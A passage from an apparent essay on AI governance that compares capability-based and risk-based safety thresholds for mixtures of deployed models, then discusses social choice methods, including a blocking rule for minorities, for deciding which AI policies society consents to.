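Current practice is closer to the component rule, mainly because developers assess one model at a time. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks from "a model or system" would be intolerable. The text, quoted in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), lets companies base thresholds on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the context of deployment. A company could therefore assess a deployed mixture of models as one system.

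Raman and colleagues found that the early frameworks of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic focused on what a model can do, such as help somebody make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also focuses on models. Its second draft, from December 2024, asked developers to state when they would stop developing or deploying "a general-purpose AI model" because its risks were too high. The final version, published in July 2025, asks for a safety report on each model.

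These texts don't discuss lotteries, so none of this is a decision against them. But a capability threshold has the same effect as the component rule. If a model can help make a weapon, sending it only 5% of conversations doesn't change what it can do, and a user who wants that help can keep starting new conversations until one reaches that model.

A risk threshold, which combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, could give a different answer. Sending fewer people to a dangerous model may make an accident less likely, so the mixture might pass where the model alone fails. Some researchers prefer risk thresholds for AI, and Raman and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk, but they also warn that risk estimates for rare or unprecedented catastrophes can span a very wide range. A developer who can't tell whether a model's risk is one in a thousand or one in a million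 can't calculate a safe weight for it, which is a good reason to keep applying such floors to each model.

### Who sets the floors

The three rules all assume that somebody has already chosen the floors. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, observe that a few people currently make most of the important choices in AI development. They propose using *social choice theory*, the mathematical study of collective decisions, at every stage, from deciding whether to build a system to deciding what to train it to do. Different groups may deserve different weights at different stages, and they want the public to set those weights democratically too, for instance through a council that deliberates with expert advice.

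Dong and colleagues study one such decision, namely which options should receive society's consent. The simplest method is to accept every option that a fixed share of voters approve. They prove that only methods of this kind both judge each option independently of the others and satisfy a few basic fairness conditions. However, such a method can ignore a minority with a strong shared objection.

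Suppose 100 people vote on the hospital's four policies and the required share is 60%. If 70 people approve of Quick, it passes, even if the other 30 all consider it unacceptable and the worst of the four. Dong and colleagues therefore propose letting a group block an option if none of its members approves of it and the share of all options that all its members prefer to it is greater than 100% minus the group's share of the voters. Here the 30 objectors all prefer the other three policies, or 75% of the options, to Quick. They can block it because 75% is more than 100% − 30% = 70%. A group of 25 could not, because the share would have to be more than 75%.

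The fixed-share method can exclude every option if people approve of too few options, but the blocking rule always leaves at least one. Dong and colleagues consider a third reason to exclude an option: a clearly better one exists. If everyone approves of Balanced, this principle gives a reason to exclude Careful and Quick, since some people object to each of them. If Balanced doesn't exist, the principle gives no reason to exclude either.

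Whether a vote applies the component rule or the lottery rule depends on what is on the ballot. If people vote on the four policies, they apply the component rule, and the 30 objectors remove Quick from every lottery. But the model of Dong and colleagues also allows a continuous range of options, such as all the lotteries over the four policies. If people vote on those, the same 30 might approve 80% Balanced and 20% Quick, because that lottery's average rate of wrong advice is low enough for them. Whoever writes the ballot makes much of the decision, so the affected parties should agree on the form of the ballot before they vote on any policy.
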